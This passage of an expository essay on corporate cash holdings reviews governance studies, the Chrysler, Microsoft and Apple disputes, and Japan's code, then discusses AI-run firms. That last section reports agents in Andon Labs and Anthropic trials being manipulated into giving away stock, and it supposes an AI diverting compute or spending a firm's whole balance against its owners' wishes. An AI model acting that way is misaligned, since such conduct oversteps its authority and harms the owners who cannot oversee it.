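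Chen, Chen, Schipper, Xu and Xue (2012), in *The Sensitivity of Corporate Cash Holdings to Corporate Governance*, found that cash holdings fell after the reform. They fell more at firms with weak governance before it, as expected if controlling owners had been hoarding cash. But they also fell more at firms that had struggled to raise money. The reform may have made it easier for those firms to issue shares, in which case they would have needed less cash even with perfect governance.

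### Foreign firms that list in the United States

A foreign company can also place itself under stricter rules by listing its shares on an American exchange. It must then meet American disclosure requirements, and shareholders can sue it in American courts. It can avoid most of these obligations if its shares trade over the counter rather than on an exchange, or if it sells them privately to large institutions.

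Frésard and Salva (2009), in *The Value of Excess Cash and Corporate Governance*, compared 868 foreign firms whose shares were listed on an exchange, traded over the counter or sold privately in the United States with 11,554 foreign firms that had not entered the American market. The data covered 44 countries from 1989 to 2005. Using the level method, they estimate that a dollar of excess cash was worth $0.59 at firms without an American listing and $0.91 more at firms with one. The premium was $1.02 for exchange listings, smaller for over-the-counter trading and absent for private sales of shares.

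The main difficulty is that firms choose when to list, often because they have good projects to fund. Those projects would make a dollar look more valuable even if managers were no more careful with it. The firms in the sample raised 70% more capital after listing, so Frésard and Salva looked separately at those that did not raise more. The premium for exchange listings fell to 54 cents, which they consider a cleaner measure of what governance adds. The premium for over-the-counter trading fell to 40 cents and was only marginally significant.

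The timing suggests that listing itself raised the value investors placed on excess cash. Before listing, they valued it no more highly at firms that would later list than at firms that never did. The premium appeared after listing and lasted for more than three years, although it shrank. Temporary optimism about new projects would explain the early peak but not the premium that remained.

The premium was also larger for firms from countries with weak shareholder protection, which had the most to gain from American rules. But over-the-counter trading brings few legal obligations, so the law cannot fully explain the premium for firms traded that way. Frésard and Salva found that excess cash gained more value at firms that attracted more financial analysts after listing, which suggests that outside scrutiny also helps. However, analysts may choose to follow promising firms, so this result has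 the same selection problem.

Like other results of the level method, these figures are unreliable as dollar amounts. Adding the average premium to the value for other firms gives about $1.50 for a dollar of excess cash, and using the cleaner premium still gives $1.13. The same method gives $2.34 for American firms. There is fairly good evidence that investors trust firms more with their cash after an exchange listing, but it doesn't show how much more.

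### The 2004 tax holiday

The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 temporarily cut the tax rate from 35% to 5.25% on foreign profits that American companies brought home. Without credits for foreign tax, a company bringing home $100 million would have kept $65 million at the old rate and $94.75 million at the new one. The tax cut made the money cheaper to use without making managers any more trustworthy, so it tested what they would do with the money.

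Congress wanted companies to invest the money they brought home from abroad in the United States, but most of it went to shareholders. In *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say*, Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes (2011) found no increase in domestic investment, employment or research at these companies. For each dollar they brought back, the companies paid shareholders another 60 to 92 cents. Treasury rules did not allow companies to use the money for dividends or buybacks, but a company could spend it on projects it had already planned and pay out the domestic money this freed.

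These companies paid out proportionally more than the eleven lawsuit winners, whose median extra payout was 29% of the award. The size of the payouts suggests that they had already funded the projects they wanted and that many managers were willing to pay out the excess cash.

Dasgupta, Li and Li used the tax holiday on repatriated cash to check their estimates of the value of cash. They compared companies that brought money home with companies that discussed doing so in their annual reports but left the money abroad. They expected cash to be worth more at the first group, which had been willing to pay tax to get it, and their model's estimates were higher for that group.

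This result is weak evidence of how investors valued the money. In the model, a retained dollar is worth more than $1 mainly at firms that are raising outside finance, so the result largely reflects that the companies bringing money home raised outside finance more often. Those companies also chose to bring the money home, so the tax cut may not have caused the difference between the groups.

### Japan's campaign against idle cash

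Japanese authorities have treated large cash balances and low share prices as failures of governance. In March 2023, the Tokyo Stock Exchange asked companies on its Prime and Standard markets to compare their returns with their cost of capital and publish plans for improvement. At the time, about half of the companies on the Prime market, which is for the largest companies, had a market value below the book value of their net assets.

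A low share price may mean that investors discount a company's cash or that they place a low value on the rest of its business, and the price alone does not show which. Suppose a company has no debt, ¥40 billion in cash and ¥60 billion in other assets, and its shares are worth ¥70 billion. If the rest of the business is worth its book value, investors are valuing the cash at only a quarter of its face value. If they value the cash in full, the business must be worth half its book value. Paying out cash would help shareholders in the first case, but in the second it would leave them with the same poor business.

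The corporate governance code deals with cash more directly. Listed companies must follow its principles or explain why they do not. In February 2026, Jiji Press, a Japanese news agency, reported that a draft revision asked boards to "constantly check whether cash and deposits are effectively used for investment". By April, the draft asked them to examine all the company's resources, including real estate, according to Jiji's *Expert Panel OKs Draft Revision of Corporate Governance Code*.

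The wording affects how easily a company can satisfy the code. Under a principle that covers only cash, a board could reduce its cash balance by buying an office block it does not need. The wider principle covers the office block too, but it may put less pressure on companies whose main problem is cash. Jiji Press' *Japan Updates Corporate Governance Code for Listed Firms* reports that the version released on 21 July 2026 still names cash and deposits as examples of the resources that boards should constantly examine.

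The code favours investment over payouts, the reverse of Jensen's remedy. It calls on boards to spend more on research and acquisitions rather than concentrate on short-term shareholder returns such as buybacks. The year before, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that companies paid too much attention to shareholders and that the government would also encourage them to use resources for workers.

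Jensen defines free cash flow as what is left after a company has funded all its worthwhile projects, so pressure to invest it can only lead to bad ones. But Japanese companies may have less free cash flow than their cash balances suggest. They learned to be cautious during the years of deflation, when idle cash kept or gained purchasing power. If that caution still leads them to pass up good projects, investing more could benefit shareholders more than a payout would. The risk of bad investments is probably greatest with acquisitions, judging by investors' poor reactions to those made by cash-rich firms elsewhere.

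Investors had hoped for payouts as well as investment. Activist funds were citing the revision to demand buybacks while it was still a draft, according to the Reuters report carried by Zawya. Makita also had the code in mind when it published its first explicit cash policy, which promises shareholders at least half of its profits. But Nicholas Smith, a strategist at the brokerage CLSA, doubted that a voluntary code could achieve much unless the government also removed companies' tax breaks.

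It is too early to judge whether the revised code has changed how much cash companies hold or how much investors value a retained yen. Companies have until July 2027 to report on how they apply it. Even then, the effect will be hard to isolate because the code covers all listed companies at once, leaving no comparison group like the firms in American states without antitakeover laws. Researchers could compare companies that had a lot of excess cash with those that had little. But inflation and pressure from activists are also giving cash-rich companies more reason to spend, while the war in the Middle East has given some of them, including Toto, a reason to wait.

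## What the discount shows at a single company

Researchers can compare thousands of firms before and after a change in the law, but an owner usually wants to know about one firm and has only its share price to go by. That price is hard to interpret, as the best-known American disputes over idle cash show.

### Chrysler and Kirk Kerkorian

Kerkorian started buying Chrysler shares in 1990, when they cost about $12 each. By April 1995 he had spent $676 million on them and received only $95 million in dividends, according to The Independent. The *Preliminary Proxy Statement* (1995) of his investment company, Tracinda Corporation, reproduces his November 1994 letter to Chrysler's board. In it he praised the managers but complained that the shares had done badly despite excellent operating results, and that Chrysler kept accumulating cash. He asked for a buyback, a higher dividend and an end to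 the company's poison pill, which deterred any shareholder from owning 10% or more.

On 1 December 1994 Chrysler's board raised the dividend by 60%, announced a $1 billion buyback and lifted the poison pill's threshold to 15%. It also confirmed that it wanted $7.5 billion in cash to get through the next recession. On 12 April 1995 Kerkorian offered $55 a share for the rest of the company, about 40% more than the market price. He planned to use $5.5 billion of Chrysler's own cash to help pay for it.

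Just before the bid, Chrysler's shares traded at about $39, which put its market value at roughly $16 billion. It had $7.3 billion in cash, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). If investors had valued that cash at 42 cents on the dollar, Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's lowest estimate for poorly governed firms, the shortfall would have been $4.2 billion, or about a quarter of the company's market value.

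Even a discount that large would have been hard to see in Chrysler's share price. The shares had fallen by 40% in about a year, from $63.50 to $38.25, as rising interest rates made investors expect weaker car sales. They traded at about five times expected earnings, a third of the multiple for a typical large company. The Los Angeles Times' *In Auto Maker, Kerkorian Sees Mileage Others May Be Missing* (1995) reports that Ford and General Motors had similarly low ratios. That similarity can't rule out a discount on Chrysler's cash, because Opler and colleagues note that Ford and General Motors held more cash than any other nonfinancial company in the S&P 500. Investors might have distrusted the cash of all three carmakers, or they might just have expected a recession.

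The two sides argued mainly about how much cash a carmaker needs. Chrysler's board rejected the bid because it would have removed over 70% of the reserve. Kerkorian replied that the company had used $4 billion over three years in its worst downturn and would still have more than that when the deal closed. He also asked why the target was $7.5 billion and not $5 billion or $10 billion. No one could tell from the share price which target was right. Chrysler's cash equalled about seven weeks of its 1994 sales, less than the two to three months that Makita aims for.

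Kerkorian failed to finance the bid. In February 1996 he agreed to stop buying shares for five years. Chrysler gave one of his allies a board seat and promised to buy back $3 billion of shares over two years and return any cash above its target. By then its shares had reached about $56. The Los Angeles Times' *Chrysler and Kerkorian Come to Compromise* attributes some of the increase to Kerkorian, but also reports that Chrysler's performance was improving and that analysts expected its earnings to grow. If the full 58-cent discount had existed, its disappearance would explain about $10 of the $17 increase. But Chrysler still held most of the cash, so the discount could have disappeared only if the new payout policy had changed what investors expected managers to do with that cash.

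Later events partly support the managers' caution. Chrysler had over $8 billion in cash when it merged with the German carmaker Daimler-Benz in November 1998, according to the trade magazine WardsAuto. It lost $1.8 billion in the second half of 2000 and was forecast to lose another $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2001. These losses total about twice the $2 billion that, according to The Independent, Kerkorian considered a sufficient reserve.

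By then, however, Daimler's managers controlled the cash. They had bought 37.3% of Mitsubishi Motors and control of the engine maker Detroit Diesel. The WardsAuto columnist argues that an independent Chrysler could have survived the downturn on its own money. Daimler sold 80.1% of Chrysler in 2007 for $7.4 billion, and the carmaker filed for bankruptcy in April 2009 despite billions in government aid (Fortune, 2013). An investor who discounted Chrysler's cash in 1995 because its managers might waste it would probably have misjudged them, and the larger risk was that someone else would decide how to spend it.

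### Microsoft's special dividend

By July 2004 Microsoft had more than $60 billion in cash. Investors had long asked for some of it, but the company said it needed to keep the money until it had settled most of the lawsuits against it. Directions on Microsoft's *Big Dividend, Buyback Announced* (2004) points out that the cash far exceeded what fines and settlements would require.

Microsoft's share price had barely changed in almost three years, although the company had generated $10.4 billion in cash in its 2003 financial year alone, according to The Vindicator's *Microsoft will return cash to stockholders*. The flat price could mean that investors gave Microsoft no credit for the added cash, or that the software business had lost about as much value as the cash added. The same ambiguity affects Japanese companies that trade below their book value.

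On 20 July 2004 Microsoft announced a special dividend of $3 a share, about $32 billion in total, and a plan to buy back up to $30 billion of its shares over four years. If investors had valued cash at 42 cents on the dollar and had not expected the dividend, news of the dividend should have raised the share price by $1.74, which is 58% of $3. The price change can test this valuation only if the payout was the only news, but in the same press release Microsoft (2004) said it had dealt with a significant part of its legal exposure, which was good news even for investors who valued the cash in full. Investors also knew that the company had linked the payout to its lawsuits, so they could expect the money as the lawsuits ended, and some of the gain would have reached the share price before July.

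Microsoft's managers also had more reason than most to avoid waste. According to figures in *Opening Windows*, Bill Gates was due about $3.5 billion of the special dividend, so he owned about 11% of the company. That is roughly twice the manager's stake in Dasgupta, Li and Li's model.

Microsoft paid shareholders the dividend of $3 a share, before tax, on 2 December 2004. At a discount of 58 cents on the dollar, they would have valued that cash at $1.26 while the company held it. Microsoft had settled many of its lawsuits with most of its reserve intact, so it had probably held far more than it needed. Shareholders had waited for the money while the company paid corporate tax on the interest, but managers had not squandered it.

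### Apple and David Einhorn

In February 2013 Apple held $137 billion in cash, more than 30% of its market value according to iMore's *What iPrefs are and why they could make sense for Apple*. David Einhorn, whose hedge fund Greenlight Capital controlled more than a million Apple shares, published an open letter on 7 February criticising how the company used its money. He cited its large cash balance and low share price relative to earnings as evidence. The shares had lost 35% in four months, according to Fortune's *What exactly does David Einhorn want from Apple?* (2013).

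A change in how investors valued Apple's cash could not explain a fall of that size. If Apple was worth about $450 billion after the fall, its shareholders had lost roughly $240 billion. Even if investors had gone from valuing the cash in full to valuing it at nothing over the four months, that would account for only $137 billion. Lower expectations of Apple's future profits are a more likely cause, because little about its governance could have changed so quickly. Apple also kept much of the cash abroad, so investors had reason to discount it for the tax due on bringing it home.

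Einhorn wanted Apple to give its shareholders free shares of a new kind that would pay a 4% dividend forever. An issue of $50 billion, for example, would commit Apple to paying $2 billion a year. Without frictions, this would not make shareholders richer, because their ordinary shares would fall in value by as much as the new shares were worth. The new shares could help them if they believed that Apple would otherwise waste the cash or hold it for too long. The proposal resembled Jensen's case for debt, although a company that misses a preferred dividend does not usually face bankruptcy.

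Apple (2013) replied the same day that its cash had exceeded its needs since early 2012, that it already planned to return $45 billion over three years and that its board was discussing further payouts. This statement is better evidence of excess cash than the share price. Apple's shares rose that day (Elmer-DeWitt, 2013), but the company had not said how much more it might pay, so the increase cannot be converted into a value per dollar. A judge later blocked a shareholder vote on a proposal that would have made it harder for Apple to issue preferred shares, and Einhorn withdrew his lawsuit on 1 March (Carrier Management, 2013). The lawsuit concerned how Apple had bundled its proposals for the vote, so the ruling did not settle whether the company held too much cash.

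### A firm priced below its own cash

A discount is easiest to see when a firm's shares are worth less than its net cash (its cash minus its debts), because no regression is needed to detect it. Suppose a firm has $400 million in cash and no debt, but its shares are worth $300 million. If the rest of the business is worth zero or more, investors are valuing each dollar of cash at 75 cents or less.

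The business can be worth less than nothing, however. If investors expect it to lose $50 million a year for two years before it closes, those losses explain the whole gap. Some losses may be unavoidable, like UNC Resources' cost of cleaning up its mines, while others may arise because managers refuse to close a hopeless business. An owner can infer from the price that investors expect the company to lose some of its cash, but needs to know the firm's obligations and plans to tell whether managers are to blame.

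A bidder could buy this firm for $300 million and collect $400 million, so its price can stay that low only if something deters or blocks a takeover, such as hidden liabilities or managers who control enough votes to prevent a sale. The discount is therefore most visible at some of the firms whose outside shareholders have the least power to correct it.

### How much noise surrounds one firm's price

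Suppose a firm worth $10 billion adds $200 million of cash in a year, and investors value each new dollar at $0.42. The firm's market value is then $116 million lower than if they valued the cash in full, a shortfall of 1.16% of its value. Suppose also that the firm's return, minus the return on similar firms, has a standard deviation of 35% a year. News unrelated to the cash then typically moves the firm's value by $3.5 billion, about 30 times the shortfall. An estimate of the value of a dollar of cash from that one year would have a standard error of $17.50.

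Averaging reduces the noise, but slowly. The standard error of an average over N independent firm-years is 35%/√N, and the shortfall is twice as large as this error when

N = (2 × 35 / 1.16)² ≈ 3,600

A researcher would therefore need about 3,600 years of data on one such firm, or one year of data on 3,600 of them, to have about a 50% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of significance. An 80% chance would require about 7,100 firm-years.

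In Dasgupta, Li and Li's model, the loss from managers' private aims is 1.3 cents per dollar. On $200 million of cash, that is $2.6 million, or 0.026% of the firm's value. Detecting a loss that small would take about 7.2 million firm-years of data. Halford and colleagues' largest sample contains 129,530 observations from 46 years. At that rate, collecting enough data would take more than 2,500 years.

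More efficient methods need fewer observations. The table uses the same 35% volatility and the same standard of two standard errors.

| Method | Loss of 58 cents per dollar | Loss of 1.3 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual return when cash rises by 2% of market value | 3,600 firm-years | 7.2 million firm-years |
| Regression on firms whose changes in cash have a standard deviation of 10% of market value | 150 firm-years | 290,000 firm-years |
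| Share-price reaction on the day a firm announces an unexpected payout of 2% of market value | 15 announcements | 29,000 announcements |

These are best cases because they assume the researcher has accounted for everything else that systematically affects prices. Halford and colleagues' replication used about 12,700 firm-years, and its estimate of the difference between well and poorly governed firms was still uncertain by roughly 24 cents either way.

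### What similar firms and announcement days add

A regression on a panel of similar firms is more precise than a simple average because it uses large changes in cash as well as small ones. Unrelated news about car sales or lawsuits also tends to average out across firms. But a rise in cash often comes with good news, which doesn't average out, so adding data makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

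An owner also has to apply the group's average to one firm, which may waste far more or far less than the rest. That firm's own history is too short to show which. If it had 20 years of data, the same volatility, and changes in cash as variable as those in the table, the estimate of a dollar's value would have a margin of error of about $1.50 either way.

Studies of announcement days avoid most unrelated news. A standard deviation of 35% a year corresponds to about 2.2% a day, so a large enough surprise can stand out even at one firm. If a company announced that it would pay out cash equal to 10% of its market value, and investors had valued that cash at 42 cents on the dollar, its shares should rise by 5.8%.

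The method works only if the payout is a surprise. Chrysler's shares fell 75 cents to $47.75 on the day in December 1994 when it announced a higher dividend and a buyback, but they had been just below $46 in mid-November, before Kerkorian made his demands. The Los Angeles Times' *Chrysler Moves to Reward Investors, Including No. 1* (1994) notes that some of the measures had been expected for months. A researcher who looked only at the announcement day might conclude that paying out cash had harmed shareholders.

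A payout announcement can also change investors' view of the business. They may take it as a sign that managers are confident about future profits, or that they have run out of good projects. An owner may learn from their reaction how investors had regarded the cash, but only after the board has decided to pay, so the reaction gives no warning while managers are still holding the cash.

### When owners are expected to act

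Owners who watch for a low share price can also make a low price harder to detect. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) modeled this problem in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, where someone uses a firm's share price to decide whether to intervene. Their examples include directors who might replace a chief executive and activists who might force a change in policy. Investors set the price before the decision, so it reflects both the firm's condition and what they expect the owner or board to do about it.

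Suppose a firm would be worth $9 billion if its managers were left alone, because they would waste $1 billion of its cash. An activist could raise its value to $10 billion by forcing them to pay out the cash. If investors are sure she will do so, the shares are already worth $10 billion. A second firm has a weaker business but honest managers, and is also worth $10 billion. The activist should intervene only at the first firm, but the two have the same price.

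She can tell them apart only with information of her own. If her estimate of each firm's value without her intervention is always off by less than $500 million, she can always distinguish $9 billion from $10 billion. If it can be off by $600 million, an estimate of $9.5 billion could come from either firm. More generally, Bond and colleagues show that her largest possible error must be less than half the gain from intervening at a firm where she is indifferent between intervening and not.

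Without information of her own, she has to rely on the price to identify the wasteful firm. If she does nothing, that firm's price falls to $9 billion and reveals the waste. She would then want to intervene, so investors would bid the price back up to $10 billion, and she could no longer tell the firms apart. No price is consistent with both what investors expect and what she will do. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trading, in which dealers stop quoting prices because they would lose money at any price.

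A moderately well-informed owner may also intervene too often. If investors think she might act at firms slightly better than her intended targets, the prices of the better firms rise. Firms with the same price are then closer in quality and harder to tell apart, so she does sometimes intervene at the wrong ones. Bond and colleagues find this for shares, whose value rises faster as a firm with debt gets healthier.

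These results hold even though the model assumes that investors collectively know the firm's true condition, apart from later events nobody can foresee. The price still cannot replace an owner's own knowledge of the firm, because she needs that knowledge to work out how much of the price comes from her expected intervention. Bond and colleagues suggest that she could also compare the prices of several of the firm's securities, publish what she knows, or set up a market in a contract that pays out if she intervenes. In the example, this contract would be worth close to its full payout at the wasteful firm and almost nothing at the other.

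Many discounts are also too small to justify the cost of intervening. Bond and colleagues cite an estimate by Taylor that replacing a chief executive costs directors the equivalent of 5.6% of the firm's value on average, in lost reputation or private benefits. An activist instead has to pay for legal battles and persuade other shareholders. But if her costs were anywhere near as large, a discount of 1.16% would not justify a campaign, and investors would have no reason to expect one. The price could then fully reflect the waste, but noise in the price would hide the discount.

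Closed-end funds, which hold a fixed pool of investments and whose shares trade on an exchange, show the problem in a simpler setting. Anyone can compare a fund's share price with the value of its investments, so a discount is visible without a model of normal cash. A large discount attracts activists, but the prospect of their intervention narrows the discount. Bond and colleagues cite a study by Bradley and others that allows for both effects, and warn that researchers who ignore one of them will find only a weak link between prices and intervention. An ordinary company may likewise have a small discount because its managers are careful with the cash, or because investors expect its owners to stop them from wasting it.

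Expected intervention can also discourage investors from finding out about waste. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) describes how a government that learns from the share price before it acts can reduce speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. The same could happen at a company with active owners. A speculator who discovers that managers are about to waste $1 billion could profit by betting against the shares, but not if the bet lowers the price and alerts the owners, who then stop the waste.

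## Whether the discount would warn the owners of an AI-run firm

Owners of an ordinary company can question the people who spend its cash. If AI systems made most of the spending decisions, owners might understand little of the reasoning, so a share price that reflected how investors expected the money to be used would be more useful to them. So far, the firms closest to this are small trials.

### What AI agents did with money

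Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, sets up small businesses and lets AI agents run them. A lead agent acts as chief executive and directs other agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and deliveries, according to Fortune (2026). People still do the physical work, but co-founder Lukas Petersson says there are no human "decision-makers". In Stockholm, the company gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

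The best-documented trial is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that the account held $61,186 five months later. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts sales and the cost of the AI at about $20,000 each. Sales averaged roughly $130 a day. Luna estimated that the shop needs about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*.

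Even at this tiny firm, the cash balance doesn't reliably show the loss. If the shop started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and had $61,186 left, it paid out about $59,000. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, and the AI cost another $20,000. That would leave less than $2,000 for stock and wages, so Andon Labs probably paid some of the costs from another account.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an earlier trial with Andon Labs in its own offices. In the first phase of Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the agent's instructions to make a profit and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The Decoder reported that Claudius lost money by selling goods below cost and handing out discounts.

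Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, after the company gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a checklist for setting prices. The company also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite this agent.

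These agents lost money mostly by being too generous or careless, and none of them hoarded cash or tried to build an empire. Luna offered an employee an advance on her pay and approved every request for time off, even when this forced the shop to close, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Anthropic suspects that the models behave this way because they were trained to be helpful. Earlier vending agents also kept buying stock because they did not register how close they were to bankruptcy, Petersson says in PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, although Luna keeps better track of its money.

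The trials are weak evidence of what a more capable system would do with billions of dollars. A person had to check each of Claudius's purchases, and customers often tried to trick it. Andon Labs also tests agents on simulated vending machines in a benchmark called Vending-Bench. Agents can make a profit in such simulations by finding the best suppliers and haggling persistently, but Accounting Today notes that they struggle to deal with real people.

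A more important case may be the AI developers themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals. People still run Anthropic, but it is large, has a great deal of cash, and plans to rely on AI for its most important work.

### The case for the signal

Investors can discount a retained dollar without knowing why managers will waste it. They would mark it down just as much if they expected an AI agent to lose money on refunds as if they expected a human chief executive to lose the same amount on acquisitions. A discount could therefore appear even if Jensen's account of managers' motives does not apply to an AI system.

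Investors also do not need to follow the system's reasoning. Anyone who knew that Claudius had sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss had a reason to pay less than a dollar for each dollar in its account, even without knowing how a language model works.

Investors might learn about AI managers faster than about human ones, because copies of one model could run thousands of companies, while a human chief executive usually runs one at a time. Anthropic found that its chief executive agent shared many of the shopkeeper agent's blind spots because both used the same model. If one firm's agent wasted money in some unusual way, investors could mark down the cash of every firm that used the same model.

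### Which firms have a share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). OpenAI remains private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not rush to go public (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). EconoTimes's *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company cut the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it had expected. Investors may have worried about how OpenAI would spend the money, or about its future profits. Researchers have little chance of separating these concerns using a price that the company negotiates every few months.

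Many AI-run businesses may never have their own share price. Andon Market is part of Andon Labs, and a large company could hand a division to AI agents without issuing new shares. Investors would then price that division's cash together with the parent's other assets.

Anthropic's price is already hard to interpret. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It received about $79.4 billion from the share offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and The Tech Portal reports a further $26 billion from a private sale of shares. If it had spent none of this money, it would have about $237 billion. Valuing that cash at 42 cents on the dollar, the lowest estimate for poorly governed firms, would cut the company's market value by $138 billion, or about 7% of its $2 trillion opening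 value. But its value had risen by about $500 billion between the offering and the first trade, although neither its governance nor its cash had changed.

### How much cash an AI developer needs

Researchers predict a firm's normal cash from the holdings of similar firms, but few firms resemble Anthropic. At the end of June, Anthropic had more cash than any company other than banks, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. It has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The table compares its September cash with four possible standards, using third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion.

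| Standard | Normal cash | Excess cash |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of annual sales, the median in Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's sample | $3 billion | $128 billion |
| Three months of sales, the most that Makita aims for | $17 billion | $115 billion |
| All commitments due within 12 months | $70 billion | $62 billion |
| All commitments | $895 billion | −$764 billion |

The last row overstates the need, because future revenue should pay for much of the computing power. But the first two rows leave out the commitments. Anthropic has to pay for most of this capacity even if demand falls, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). This mismatch is a strong precautionary reason to hold cash.

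The payments also come in large lumps. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver. That is more than twice the company's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. The September balance may have been far too large if revenue keeps growing quickly, or far too small if growth stops.

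Outsiders disagreed on the size of the commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a September report of at least $518 billion over a decade and an October estimate of up to $807 billion, though the two figures counted different things. The October filing left the total blank.

Such a firm might also show no discount in theory, because governance does not affect the value of cash at a firm that is raising money in Halford and colleagues' framework. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50. At the opening price, new shareholders received shares worth $1.34 for each dollar the company raised. If that price was right, an extra dollar of the company's own cash would have saved existing shareholders up to $1.34. Investors' distrust might therefore not affect the value of an AI developer's cash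 until the developer stops raising money.

### Surplus that is no longer cash

A firm that signs a long contract for computing power commits its cash to a supplier long before spending it. Jensen also wanted firms to commit their future cash flow, but to lenders. If the contract is a mistake, the firm's market value should fall when investors learn of it, but an extra dollar of cash may become more valuable because the firm needs more money to meet its obligations. If the firm is close to bankruptcy, an extra dollar may instead be worth little to shareholders because most of it would go to suppliers. In either case, the value of an extra dollar would not show whether the contract was wasteful.

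The firm can also misuse computing power after paying for it. Anthropic shares its computing power among all its work and does not disclose the split, according to Tom's Hardware. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use.

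Suppose an AI system that allocated this capacity used a tenth of the internal share for work the owners did not want. That would cost them about $590 million in six months without changing the company's cash. The balance sheet might show the same servers and bills as before. Shareholders would eventually notice if the company's products suffered, but a researcher who studied only its cash would not.

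### Whether investors could foresee misuse

The discount gives a warning only if investors expect the misuse before it happens. Their best evidence is the system's past spending, which may quickly become outdated when the model changes. Human chief executives also leave, but rarely as often as every few months, whereas Project Vend used three different Claude models within a year. PYMNTS reported that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it was using Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended firing an employee in August.

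An agent's good behaviour in one setting may also be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Claudius had come to have few losing weeks in Anthropic's offices, partly because employees had tired of trying to trick it. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal then tested a machine of their own and manipulated the agent into giving away its whole inventory. The business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An investor who had relied on the office results would have greatly overvalued that machine's cash.

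Some misuse might come from inaction. Luna wrote an attendance policy but lost track of it, so an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs prompted the agent to check. Petersson says in The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that agents often fail to act unless prompted. An agent that nobody asked to review payouts might leave cash idle for years. Investors could predict this more easily than a sudden acquisition, but it would cost them less because idle cash still earns interest.

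Weakly governed American firms took years to run down their excess cash, which gave investors time to notice the pattern. An AI system that began to misuse cash could commit a company's whole balance in an afternoon if it had access to the accounts. The share price would then fall only after the loss, too late to warn the owners.

### Owners who can't outvote the founders

Anthropic's public shareholders could do little about a discount. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The founders' share and the trust's shares carry no right to profits. Four of the seven founders can decide how their share votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

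UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the prospectus warns this structure could hinder an unwanted merger or takeover offer. Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, the board will switch to staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against hostile bidders, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A researcher who measured governance by takeover defences would probably class Anthropic as poorly governed, even though the structure is meant to protect its mission.

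A discount might be easier to see where no activist can remove it, but the shareholders who saw it could only sell. Their selling might lower the share price and make it more expensive to raise money, which matters to a firm with $895 billion of commitments. That pressure would be weaker while the firm had plenty of cash, which is also when waste is most likely.

Andon Labs could supervise Luna without a share price. Its researchers read the agent's messages, asked it about the forgotten policy, reviewed its recommendation and carried out the dismissal themselves. Owners of a larger AI-run firm might be able to do something similar, since software can log every payment and message, but they would need the legal right to see those logs and enough time or help to understand them.

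### Blockchain organisations worth less than their treasuries

The discount has been much easier to see in some blockchain organisations. Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation hold tradable tokens, which usually let them vote on how to spend a shared treasury. Programs on the blockchain carry out some of the decisions, and anyone can look up what the treasury holds. Investors can therefore compare the treasury with the market value of the tokens, as they can with a closed-end fund, without having to model how much cash the organisation would normally hold.

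In 2023 the tokens of Aragon, a project that makes software for decentralised autonomous organisations, traded for less than the treasury behind them. Activist token holders, including the investment firm Arca, pressed Aragon to close the gap. In May, the Swiss association that controlled the treasury halted a plan to hand it to token holders and called the campaign a coordinated attack. In November the association said it would dissolve and let holders exchange their tokens for most of the treasury, which was worth roughly $155 million.

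The discount correctly reflected doubt about whether the money would reach token holders, and it attracted activist investors willing to fight for the money. But it didn't show whether the association would waste the treasury or refuse to pay it out. The organisation was meant to let members govern through software, yet the activists still needed the people who controlled the treasury to release the money.

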